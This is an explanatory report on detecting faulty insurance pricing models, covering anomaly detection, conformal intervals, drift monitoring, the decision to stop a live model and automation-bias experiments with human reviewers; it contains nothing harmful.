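Tax software closely resembles a rating engine, because both apply many interacting rules to a person's data. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) expresses tax law as relations between pairs of taxpayers. One relation compares someone aged 65 or over with a younger person who is otherwise identical. Another requires that entering an amount for a tax credit not change the result for someone who does not qualify for the credit. An insurer could write the same kind of relation for a discount.

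Real pricing models do break such rules. In *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, the researchers varied the claims history of 1,000 motor policyholders and recalculated each one's predicted claim frequency. Their single regression tree predicted fewer claims for some people when their history got worse.

Building the rule into the model would prevent this. In credit scoring, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that such constraints had a modest effect on how well models ranked borrowers but a larger one on calibration. The effect on calibration matters more to an insurer, which charges the predicted amount.

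The £835 quote passes this test because the price should rise with mileage, and it does, from £475 at 8,000 miles to £835 at 80,000. If another check flags the quote, the software can still help find the cause by replacing each answer in turn with a typical value and identifying which replacement brings the price closest to the reference. Here that answer would be mileage, but the software cannot determine whether the figure is a typing error or reflects a long commute.

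Testing ten answers on each of 200,000 quotes means two million extra calculations a day. An insurer can avoid most of these by testing only a sample of quotes, plus any quote that has failed another check.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest looks for unusual records without anyone specifying what a faulty one looks like. To build each tree, it takes a random sample of quotes, for example 256, picks a random field, such as mileage, and splits the quotes at a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every quote is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual quotes tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The forest builds many trees from different samples and averages the number of splits for each quote.

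The standard score, in the notation of *RIFT* (2026), is

score = 2^(−E[h] / c), with c = 2H − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ

where E[h] is the average number of splits for the quote, ψ is the sample size and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(ψ − 1). For samples of 256, c is about 10.2. A quote that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores 0.71. The insurer chooses the score above which it flags a quote.

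Suppose the driver's quote is in the sample and nobody else drives more than 30,000 miles. A random mileage split between 0 and 80,000 has a 62.5% chance of landing above 30,000 and isolating the quote. But with 20 fields, only one first split in 20 is on mileage, so the chance that the first split isolates the driver through mileage is only about 3%. Adding fields unrelated to the fault makes it harder to find.

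*Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) points out that an isolation forest also has a problem with quotes that arrive after training, because its splits were chosen without them and each new quote falls into an existing branch. As with boosted trees, the forest then can't distinguish between mileages above its highest mileage split.

Of the published tests covered here, the closest to insurance pricing uses health insurance records. In *A Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Framework in Life Insurance Contracts*, Groll, Khanna and Zeldin (2024) planted four unusual records in each of two public datasets, one of which included premiums.

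| Method | Planted records found (of 4), small dataset | Records flagged of 990 | Planted records found (of 4), large dataset | Records flagged of 24,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 14 | 2 | 395 |
| Isolation forest | 4 | 342 | 4 | 1,974 |
| Autoencoder | 4 | 224 | 4 | 705 |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record and tries to rebuild it, so a badly rebuilt record is probably unusual. The autoencoder and the isolation forest found every planted record, but the isolation forest flagged more than a third of the small dataset. If the planted records were the only faults, its precision was 1.2% in that dataset and 0.2% in the large one. The true precision may be higher, because nobody checked whether the other flagged records contained errors.

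Four planted records are also too few to measure a detection rate. A method that finds only half of such faults would still find all four one time in 16. Groll and colleagues adjusted the nearest-neighbour method by hand to find as many planted records as possible, which an insurer looking for unknown faults could not do. They also tested stored contracts rather than live quotes. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) applied an isolation forest to motor insurance, but used it to predict claims from driving data, not to check prices.

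Results from retail are better. In Walmart's test, an isolation forest with 121 fields found 58% of the faults with a precision of 76%. However, Ramakrishnan and Li had removed normal items with extreme values from the data, and these are the most likely to cause false alarms. A random forest, which learns from past examples of faults, scored 94% on both measures. It needed 1,069 known faults for training, so an insurer that has never recorded its wrong quotes could not train one.

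### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval gives a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability. Conformal prediction can produce one from almost any model. In its split form, the insurer fits the model on some of its policies and measures the errors on others. With n policies in the second group, the interval for a new customer is

prediction ± q

where q is the kth smallest absolute error and k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1, so with 999 policies q is the 900th smallest error. The interval contains the new value at least 90% of the time even if the model is poor, provided the new customer comes from the same population as the others.

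These intervals are poorly suited to checking prices because they describe claims, which vary enormously. *Conformal prediction for frequency-severity modeling* (Graziadei, Marques and colleagues, 2023) used data on 163,212 Belgian motor policies, about 89% of them without a claim. Its 90% intervals for the average claim cost on a policy had an average width of €2,902 with a gamma regression and €1,334 with random forests. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in both cases, as intended. But the method could not distinguish a sound pure premium of £320 from a wrong one of £608, because both are possible claim amounts.

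Better methods can make the intervals narrower, though none can remove the randomness of accidents. Manna, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-free inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie loss*, divided each error by its expected size for that customer. In simulations with a boosted model, this gave the narrowest intervals that kept the target coverage.

The guarantee also holds only on average across customers. If the intervals cover 92% of ordinary drivers but only 50% of the unusual drivers who make up 5% of customers, overall coverage is still about 90%. Hong (2025), in *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem*, explains that intervals of limited width cannot guarantee coverage for each kind of customer.

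*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026) constructs intervals for the expected cost instead. The method groups customers with similar predictions and estimates a range for the group's average claims, and the range narrows as data accumulate. This is much closer to what a price check needs. But the wrong mileage puts the driver in the group with predictions near £608. If the model is calibrated, that group does cost about £608 on average, so the interval gives no reason to doubt the price.

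Insurers may get more from conformal prediction by applying it to the gap between two prices, P and R. They could take 9,999 past quotes that staff have confirmed as sound, calculate |ln(P/R)| for each, and use the 9,990th smallest value as the threshold. The false alarm rate for new sound quotes would then average at most 0.1%, even if the gaps aren't normally distributed. This guarantee doesn't cover how many faults the check finds, and it no longer holds when the tariff or the mix of customers changes. The software costs almost nothing to run, so most of the expense is in confirming the 9,999 quotes.

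### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose an insurer issues 200,000 quotes a day and 100 of them are faulty, a share f of 0.05%. If a check catches a share d of the faults and has a false alarm rate a, its precision is

d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

The table compares a loose check with a strict one, at two minutes per review.

| | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults caught | 90% | 70% |
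| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Faulty quotes flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Sound quotes flagged | 1,999 | 200 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 26% |
| Review time per day | 70 hours | 9 hours |

The loose check has a false alarm rate of 1%, but because this applies to 199,900 sound quotes, about 22 of every 23 quotes it flags are sound. Reviewing all 2,089 flagged quotes would keep ten reviewers busy for a seven-hour shift. The strict check flags about 270. The loose check catches 20 more faults but takes 61 more hours of review, or about three hours per extra fault, even if reviewers never make a mistake.

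At £1 per review, each of those 20 faults costs about £91 to find. That might be worthwhile if every quote became a policy, but only 4% do in the earlier example. The insurer could therefore run the strict check on every quote and the loose one only when a customer decides to buy. If flagged quotes sell at the usual rate, the loose check would flag about 84 purchases a day, which would take less than three hours to review. Prices that are too low sell more often, so this arrangement focuses reviews on the faults that cost the insurer most, but it doesn't help overcharged customers who have already gone elsewhere.

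Customers are often better than underwriters at catching wrong answers. Asking 2,089 people a day to confirm their mileage affects about 1% of customers and takes no staff time. Staff can then concentrate on flags that a customer cannot explain, such as a gap between two models given the same data.

Walmart's experience suggests that precision in use will be lower than in tests. Walmart aimed for at least 80% precision with its random forest, which it combined with the simpler log-ratio check. Ramakrishnan and Li report 5,205 alerts over two months, of which staff resolved only 1,625, typically after a week or two. Staff marked 53.5% of the resolved alerts as real faults. A review of 100 alerts they had marked as false alarms found that about half involved wrong data, usually a competitor's price, even though the item's own price was correct. Counting such cases as faults raises the precision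 to 76.2%. Nobody could measure the share of faults caught, because the total number of faults was unknown.

Insurers would find precision harder to measure, because they cannot look up a driver's expected claims the way Walmart's staff could look up what an item cost. An insurer can verify the mileage or recalculate the price from the approved tariff, and it should record which of these it did before calling a flag false.

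### Customers who are unusual but correctly priced

Outlier checks can penalise people for being unusual. A courier who really drives 80,000 miles, or the owner of a rare car, may face extra questions even though the engine priced them correctly. They may also get no immediate quote, which on a comparison site may amount to a refusal.

A low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among unusual customers. Suppose 2% of 200,000 customers are unusual, and the check wrongly flags 25% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 1,000 of the 4,000 unusual customers and 980 of the other 196,000. The overall rate is about 1%, but an unusual customer is 50 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as any other customer.

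Insurers can reply that these customers also need checking most, because models have little data on them and a strange combination of answers is more likely to expose a mistake in the tariff. This is a good reason to review their quotes, but a poor reason to make them wait or charge them more. A flag that only prompts a question about mileage delays the courier by a few seconds, whereas one that automatically withholds the quote may prevent the courier from buying.

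Whether a courier is flagged also depends on the comparison used. An isolation forest flags couriers because few people drive that far. A reference model with verified mileage would also price the courier at about £835 and raise no flag, because it compares the price with the customer's own risk. The insurer can also store the verified mileage so the customer does not have to prove it every year.

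None of this works for people with no independent record of their circumstances, such as a driver who has just arrived from abroad. For them, the insurer has to accept more false alarms or miss more faults. It should at least measure the false alarm rate separately for such groups by reviewing a random sample of their flagged and unflagged quotes.

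## Spotting a faulty model in live use and deciding to stop it

Suppose someone accidentally swaps the age factors of two groups in the rating engine. Drivers aged 25 to 29 should have a factor of 1.52 and pay £561, but the engine quotes them £475. It quotes drivers aged 30 to 34 £561 instead of £475. Neither price is odd enough for a check on single quotes to flag, so the insurer has to find the fault in the combined figures for thousands of quotes, sales and claims, some of which become available much sooner than others.

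| Signal | First useful | If a group pays too little | If a group pays too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data and quoted prices | Within hours | More quotes in low price bands | More quotes in high price bands |
| Sales rates | Within days | Sales jump | Sales fall |
| Complaints | Within weeks | Usually none | More complaints, mainly at renewal |
| Claims | After months or years | More claims than the price allows for | Fewer claims than the price allows for |

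### Data and prices within hours

The first data to arrive are customers' answers and the prices they were given. Nirvana, the insurer that compares its risk scores from one day to the next, also watches for a slow rise in missing scores. Scores go missing when a data field disappears from a system that feeds the model, or when staff run the model on a type of customer its developers didn't plan for.

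The usual summary of a change in distribution is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

where e is the expected share of quotes in a band, such as last quarter's share, and a is the actual share. Suppose the low, middle and high price bands normally hold 50%, 30% and 20% of quotes, and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

(−0.10) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

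This is below 0.1, a common level for a first alarm, even though the top band has grown by half. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services and notes that this threshold's error rate is unknown.

A fixed threshold cannot suit groups of different sizes. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of bands and n and m are the numbers of quotes in the two periods. With three bands and 200,000 quotes in each period, that average is 0.00002, so chance does not explain an index of 0.063. But for a group with 100 quotes a day, compared with a long past period using ten bands, the average is about 0.09. For each group, an insurer can calculate the index for a few hundred past days without known faults and set the alarm just above those values.

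With enough data, tests of statistical significance flag trivial changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply chain models in live use, in which every test on the data distributions was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in operation.

Prices may shift because the tariff has changed or because the customers have. To find out which, the insurer can reprice a fixed set of test customers every hour. Their data never change, so a new price without an approved release means something in the engine has changed. After a release, their prices should match the approved tariff. A single test driver aged 27 would reveal the swapped age factors on the first morning.

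However, none of these checks can detect a change in claims if customers' data stay the same. If repair costs rise by 10%, drivers still report the same ages and mileages, the engine still charges £475, and the index stays at zero. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, planting several kinds of drift and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect measures detected the drift in every test where the input data changed, but missed it when only the relation between the data and fraud changed.

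A model can deteriorate considerably while its inputs stay the same. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, trained a gradient boosting model to predict which technology workers had sought mental health treatment. They then simulated workers for whom the link between trouble at work and seeking treatment steadily weakened. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but three kinds of test on the input data did not reliably detect the problem. One test gave a warning when the link had weakened by only 5% and the model was still working normally. The data came from a survey and the drift was artificial, but input tests have the same limitation for any model that deteriorates in this way, including a pricing model.

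### Sales and complaints

On comparison sites, an insurer that underprices a group quickly attracts more customers from that group. Suppose 2,000 drivers aged 25 to 29 ask for a quote each day and 4% of them, or 80, normally buy. On the day after the factors are swapped, 140 buy. Daily sales have a standard deviation of about nine, so 140 is nearly seven standard deviations above normal. Claims, expenses and commission for these drivers come to about £497 per policy, so the insurer loses about £22 on each policy it sells for £475. At 140 sales a day, it would lose £1.1 million over a year.

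Sales can also jump because a competitor has raised its prices or an advertisement has worked. The insurer can check its position on the comparison site and whether its own prices or its competitors' have changed. It should also look at neighbouring groups, because if sales to drivers aged 30 to 34 fall on the same day, the tariff is the more likely cause.

In small groups, a rise in sales is easier to detect than a fall. If 100 drivers ask for a quote each day and four normally buy, a day without sales happens by chance about once in 60 days, while a day with 12 or more sales happens less than once in 1,000 days. Overcharging, which reduces sales, can therefore go unnoticed for longer than undercharging.

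In *Report of the Model Validation and Monitoring in Personal Lines Pricing*, the British actuaries Berry, Hemming and colleagues (2009) found that a model of sales through comparison sites could deteriorate within a very short time. They suggested that insurers consider refitting such models at least every three months. To detect a sudden fault, it is therefore often better to compare current sales with last week's than with an old model's prediction. Berry and colleagues also noted that sales figures may take a few weeks to become final, partly because the same customer may ask for several quotes.

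Complaints arrive later and are most useful if staff record the tariff version and the customer's rating factors with each one. Twenty complaints from one age group are easy to miss among 500 about price increases in general, but they stand out once someone sorts the complaints by age.

### Why claims take so long

The actual-to-expected ratio is the number of claims divided by the number predicted. If a group makes 440 claims and the insurer expected 400, the ratio is 1.10. The standard deviation of a claim count is roughly the square root of the expected number, here 20, so the excess of 40 is two standard deviations. But if the insurer expected only 25 claims, the standard deviation is five, and a 10% excess is half a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

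The same reasoning gives the number of expected claims an insurer needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% error, with a 5% false alarm rate:

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 784

At 0.08 claims a year, this takes 9,800 policy-years. An insurer with 240,000 policies accumulates that much cover in about two weeks, but for a new tariff it can count only policies sold since the launch. If it sells 20,000 a month, it needs about three and a half months. For a group that makes up 2% of sales, it needs about two and a half years, provided the customers renew on the same tariff.

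Checking the cost of claims takes even more data because some claims cost far more than others. If the standard deviation of claim costs is twice the average, the insurer needs five times as many claims, or 3,920.

The insurer should also calculate expected claims from the factors the engine applied. In the age example, the approved model correctly predicts the claims of drivers aged 25 to 29, so the ratio of their actual claims to its predictions is about 1.00. The fault shows up only when the insurer compares their actual claims with the lower claim cost built into the £475 price.

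Customers may report an accident weeks later, and an injury claim can take years to settle. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that late outcomes only delay an estimate if the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome, but can otherwise bias it. In motor insurance the delay does depend on the outcome, because large claims usually take longer to settle, so early figures understate the cost of claims. Berry and colleagues suggest comparing recent claims with older ones at the same stage of settlement. This works as long as the claims department hasn't changed how fast it settles claims.

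Some outcomes never arrive, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a paper on how to intervene in a model as data drift, gives these an infinite waiting time. For an insurer, the missing outcomes are claims on the 96% of quotes that do not lead to a sale, so it can never use claims to check the prices that drove customers away.

Insurers can get an earlier warning by grouping claims by the date the policy was sold rather than the date of the accident, as Berry and colleagues recommend after a change in rating or marketing. This separates the claims of customers who bought after the change from those of earlier customers. Comparisons over less than a year also need to allow for seasonal differences.

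A higher claim count may mean that competitors have improved their models. Berry and colleagues give the example of every insurer except one adopting a new rating factor. The others can offer low-risk customers a lower price, so the remaining insurer attracts more of the high-risk ones. Its claims rise, but its model may still appear to have the correct factors. An actuary who attributes the whole rise to inflation would raise everyone's price without fixing the cause.

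### Watching every month without crying wolf

An insurer that tests a sound model every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A stricter level reduces the false alarms but also makes real faults harder to detect. Cumulative-sum charts help by adding up small deviations:

new total = max(0, old total + actual claims − allowance)

Suppose the insurer expects 100 claims a month and wants to detect a rise to 110. It sets the allowance at 105, halfway between the two, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 30.

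| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 108 | 112 | 109 | 111 | 110 | 112 |
| Running total | 3 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 32 |

No month is more than 1.2 standard deviations above expectation, but the chart raises the alarm in month six. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good months does not hide a later deterioration. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every nine years when the model is sound, and takes about six months to detect a true 10% rise. A simpler rule that raises the alarm at 120 claims in any one month would be about as fast but give a false alarm every three years.

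Another group of tests keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a limit however long the insurer watches. These tests work like a bet. The insurer starts with £1 of play money and bets against the model each time a new outcome arrives. If the model is sound, the money does not grow on average, and

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the insurer raises the alarm at £20. It can check the result every day and stop whenever it likes without raising α above 5%.

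*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a test for changes in a model's calibration. The test finds where each outcome falls within the range of values the model predicted, for example at the 90th percentile, and bets that the pattern of these percentiles will change. Farran simulated 10,000 data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The test gave a false alarm in 3.8% of them. It needed an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that started in a small part of the data and spread.

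ADWIN, an older method, did better in this experiment, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. But its guarantee does not cover indefinite monitoring, so its false alarms would add up over a longer period. Page-Hinkley, a cumulative-sum test, gave a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams. Farran used the software's default settings for every older method, so this result is a reason to avoid copying settings rather than to reject cumulative-sum charts.

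Farran's test would probably be slower for individual motor policies. Most of them have no claim in a year, so their percentiles would be largely random and give the test little evidence. Monthly totals for each group contain more information, but seasonal changes could then cause false alarms. The test also raises the alarm when calibration improves, and it doesn't detect a model that has been equally wrong from the start.

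Late outcomes weaken these tests further. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the results of successive bets no longer gives a valid test when forecasts are made more than one period ahead. One correction restores validity but severely reduces the test's power. An insurer faces a similar problem because it sells thousands of new policies before it knows the claims on the old ones.

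*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a test that takes the month's total number of bad loans as given and checks only whether the model still distinguishes properly between risky and safe borrowers. A motor insurer could use the same idea to tell a general rise in accidents, which calls for a higher base rate, from a fault in the rating factors.

### A framework for non-life pricing

Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025), in *Model Monitoring*, propose a yearly procedure for non-life insurance. The insurer uses the Gini index to test whether the model still ranks customers by risk as well as it did on older data that the developers held back. Resampling those older data shows how much the index varies by chance. The insurer then tests calibration, first for the portfolio as a whole and then at each price level. If only the overall level is wrong, the insurer can adjust all prices and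 keep the model. If the ranking has deteriorated or particular price levels are wrong, the model needs an update.

They tested the procedure on 67,801 French motor policies with simulated claims, so they knew the true claim frequencies. The GLM they monitored lacked some of the true risk factors, as an insurer's model usually does. They then increased either the claims of drivers over 30, by an amount that rose with age, or everyone's claims, by 10%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed.

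| Planted change in claims | Ranking test, p-value | Calibration test, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 15% more at age 60 | 0.20 | – |
| 25% more at age 60 | 0.02 | – |
| 40% more at age 60 | 0.02 | – |
| 10% more for everyone | 0.72 | 0.004 |

The ranking test missed the 10% rise because the order of customers had not changed, while the calibration test detected it and correctly identified it as a change in the overall level. At the usual 5% significance level, the ranking test also missed the smallest age-related change, which is a serious failure because claims had risen by 15% for 60-year-olds and by more for older drivers.

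Brauer and colleagues consider a 5% significance level too strict for monitoring, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, while a missed fault leaves a deteriorating model in use. They suggest that a level of 32% or higher may be more appropriate, but leave the choice to the insurer. At 32%, an insurer with 15 sound claims models would start about five unnecessary reviews a year. That number is reasonable if a review takes an analyst a few days, but far too high if each alarm stops sales.

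Data preparation can also cause false alarms. Brauer and colleagues split policy records into shorter periods, as insurers' systems often do, and refitted the model. The model's factors stayed the same, but the Gini index fell from 0.289 to 0.277, about one standard deviation, and the deviance almost tripled. An insurer that changes how it stores policies could wrongly conclude that a sound model has deteriorated.

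Berry and colleagues had rejected the Gini index for monitoring claims models because seasonal effects dominated it. In their data on damage to customers' own cars, the index was lower in the last quarter of every year than in the other three. They preferred a measure based on deviance, which Brauer and colleagues avoid because it is sensitive to outliers and has no fixed scale. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since comparing whole years removes most of the seasonal effect. Berry and colleagues also partly solved the scale problem by dividing the deviance by that of a model with one price for everyone.

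The yearly procedure is too slow for sudden faults. In the timetable Brauer and colleagues describe, actuaries build a model in 2024, use it to price 2025, and decide during 2025 whether to keep it for 2026. The latest complete claims data at that point are from 2024, before the model had priced any policies. The procedure can show that the model no longer fits, but an error in the 2025 rating engine would not appear in those data.

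### From alert to revalidation

Firms need to decide in advance what a monitoring system will measure and what they will do with the results. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes four steps, in which firms register the model, store its data and predictions, calculate the chosen measures, and use them to trigger an alert, a report or retraining. In the age example, the alert should give the group, the tariff version and the number of sales, 140 against the usual 80. It should go to an analyst on duty, because a shared inbox may go unread until Monday.

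The analyst first has to find out whether the alert is real by checking whether the sales figures are complete, whether marketing or a competitor has changed something, and whether the engine's prices match the approved tariff. For the swapped factors, the last check is enough to find the fault in minutes. Other faults take longer. Berry and colleagues suggest that firms keep a list of events, such as internal or external changes, that should trigger a review of whether a model is still valid. They also found that nobody can know before a detailed investigation whether a model needs a simple refit or a complete rebuild.

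If the analyst cannot rule out a serious fault, the case goes to a named person with the authority to stop the model, because a pricing committee that meets once a month would act too late. EIOPA expects escalation procedures but sets no deadline, so the insurer has to set its own, such as one hour. The decision-maker also needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

The decision-maker can correct the fault immediately or stop the model first. Swapping two rows back takes minutes, but a hurried change to a live engine can introduce another fault. It is usually safer to stop quoting from the faulty table, test the correction on a copy of the engine and then release the correction. The insurer may need to stop the model only for the two affected age groups.

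During the stop, the engine uses a fallback tariff, an older or simpler one that the insurer has already approved. The fallback needs regular updates. If it is a year old and claim costs have since risen by 10%, it charges £475 when it should charge £515. It must also not depend on the faulty part, since a fallback that uses the same age table returns the same wrong prices. In American states where insurers file their rates, the fallback normally has to be filed too. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) suggests running simpler methods alongside a live model as controls. An insurer that runs its fallback this way can see what prices it would charge before having to use it.

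The insurer then looks for everyone who received a wrong price. It can do this reliably only if it stored each customer's answers and the tariff version with every quote. It recalculates every quote since the release to find the correct price. If 90 drivers aged 30 to 34 each paid about £86 too much, the insurer owes them around £7,700 in total, plus any interest. Customers who were quoted too much and left are harder to compensate, but the insurer can invite them to get a new quote. It will usually honour the policies it sold too cheaply until they expire.

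British firms must also tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told. This leaves room for judgement about small errors, so the escalation procedure should name the person who decides and require a written reason for not reporting. Waiting for a final count of affected customers is a poor reason, because the insurer can report an estimate and correct it later.

Before the main model goes back into use, someone other than the person who corrected it should test it again. For the swapped factors, this means checking the factors in the engine against the approved tariff. If the correction involved refitting the model, the insurer needs to compare the old and new prices in full. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) warns that an update can considerably change both a model's structure and its predictions. Brauer and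 colleagues add that related risk factors can shift relative to each other in a refit, especially for groups with little data. A correction for young drivers could therefore change pensioners' prices.

### When to stop

Often the insurer has to decide before it knows whether there is a fault. Stopping is worthwhile if

probability of a fault × hourly loss from leaving it > hourly cost of stopping

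Suppose sales rise in every group after a release and nobody knows why. The insurer sells 500 policies an hour. If there is a fault, each policy earns £80 less than it should, so leaving the model on costs £40,000 an hour. The fallback tariff earns about £5,000 an hour less than a sound main model. The insurer should therefore stop the model if the probability of a fault is above 5,000 / 40,000, or 12.5%, which means stopping can be right even when a fault is unlikely.

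An insurer without a fallback would have to stop selling altogether. At a normal profit of £47.50 per policy, that would cost it £23,750 an hour, and the threshold for stopping would rise to a 59% probability that the prices are wrong. Below that threshold, the insurer has good reason to keep selling, even if its prices are more likely than not to be wrong.

The rule needs an estimate of the probability. Suppose 2% of releases contain a serious fault, and sales jump after 80% of faulty releases and 5% of sound ones. After a jump, the probability of a fault is

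(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 25%

This is twice the threshold, so the insurer should switch to the fallback while it investigates.

The hourly loss is harder to estimate because a low price also attracts more customers. If the fault doubles sales to 1,000 an hour, the loss rises to about £56,000 and the threshold falls to 9%. *A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance* (2025), which links errors in pricing models to financial results, identifies customers' response to price as the hardest of its parameters to estimate. Insurers have to estimate this response separately for each product. A rough range is enough if every value in it leads to the same decision on whether to stop the model.

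Switching may also have a cost. Suppose that changing to another tariff and back costs £20,000 in staff time and testing, and that the investigation takes four hours. Stopping then costs £40,000, including the switch, while leaving a fault costs £160,000, so the threshold is 25%. This fixed cost matters less the longer the investigation is likely to take.

An insurer that counts only its own gains and losses will rarely stop a model that overcharges people. If 500 customers an hour each pay £86 too much, the insurer takes £43,000 an hour more than it should. When it decides whether to stop the model, the insurer has to count that amount as a loss to customers, whether or not it expects to refund them.

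Insurers rarely need to stop a pricing model just because it is slowly going out of date. Berry and colleagues tested the effect of using data six months newer in the part of a motor model that predicts how often customers' own cars are damaged. They estimated that the newer data improved cost estimates by only £40,000 a year for a million vehicles, or less than £5 an hour. They warn that this figure is not the same as profit and that the question needs more research. Still, the estimated benefit is so small that an insurer can refit an ageing model on its normal timetable and reserve stops for sudden faults.

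### Why people wait, and why software should not always decide

Some pricing errors at insurers have lasted for years, partly because stopping a model has an immediate cost and everyone knows who ordered it, while the loss from an underpriced policy appears months later among thousands of claims. The first sign of underpricing is also a rise in sales, which a sales team welcomes. The manager who has to stop the model may have approved it or have a bonus that depends on sales.

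A good decision to stop a model can also look bad afterwards. With a 25% probability of a fault, the insurer is right to stop, but three times out of four it will find nothing wrong. If managers criticise the decision-maker whenever that happens, that person will start waiting for proof. In the example, waiting one 16-hour trading day for better sales figures costs an average of £160,000, while a day on the fallback costs £80,000. Insurers can reduce the pressure to wait by agreeing the threshold beforehand and judging a stop by what people knew at the time.

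Frequent false alarms make people slower to respond. Solozobov warns that such alarms erode trust in monitoring, particularly when a system treats every change in the data as a drop in performance.

Software can stop a model within seconds, without human approval and unaffected by anyone's bonus, but it can also stop a sound model by mistake. An insurer that tests 50 groups every day at the 1% level gets a false alarm every other day on average. The monitoring system can also fail. If the feed of sales data breaks, sales appear to fall to zero everywhere, which would trigger an automatic stop. A competitor that sends thousands of artificial quote requests to study the insurer's prices could trigger one too. Without a good fallback, drivers whose cover ends at midnight might then be unable to renew, although the law requires them to have insurance.

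These objections are much weaker when the test is exact. If the engine returns £475 for a test driver and the approved tariff gives £561, changes in competitors' or customers' behaviour cannot explain the difference. Software can reasonably switch the affected group to the fallback at once, provided it repeats the calculation and alerts the person on duty. A jump in sales or claims has too many possible causes besides a faulty model to justify an automatic switch, so a person should decide, with the threshold and fallback prepared in advance. If nobody can respond at night, the insurer can let software make a temporary switch that someone must confirm or reverse in the morning.

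## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

When a check holds back a quote or a chart raises an alarm, a person still has to recognise the fault. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them outputs the researchers knew were wrong and measuring how well they corrected them. The main experiments use apartment prices, credit decisions, figures from company reports, school marks and loan applications, not insurance prices. How far each result applies to an insurer depends mostly on what the participants could see and how often they saw errors.

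### Automation bias and how to measure it

Suppose the £835 quote appears on an underwriter's screen next to an odometer record showing 8,000 miles a year. An underwriter who releases the quote anyway shows automation bias, accepting the software's price despite the evidence against it. Without the odometer record, the underwriter lacks the information to question the price. The insurer can supply that information by buying better data, but this won't correct automation bias.

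Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, take four explanations for such errors from research on how people check survey answers. People try to save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, let their liking for a source replace scrutiny, and assume a system's output follows some logic even when it is wrong.

Counting how often people agree with software does not measure automation bias, because people should agree with it when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter classification, which requires the person's own answer before any advice:

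| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which 48 participants agreed with an AI system's recommendations 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a sample of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about six points or more. Even a large fall in agreement would have been hard to interpret, because the measure counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so participants might have been rejecting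 good recommendations.

### Overpriced apartments

The closest test of whether people notice an implausible price is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a regression model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model explained 82% of the variation in prices but ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overestimated the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

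In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each one, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had too many bathrooms. Some participants saw a model's predicted price and its coefficients, others saw only the predicted price, and a control group had no model. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

For the two odd apartments, people with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, probably because the model's price anchored them. Those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who did not. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test statistics. It was about a third of a standard deviation in the second experiment, which used 750 new participants and prices closer to typical US home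 prices.

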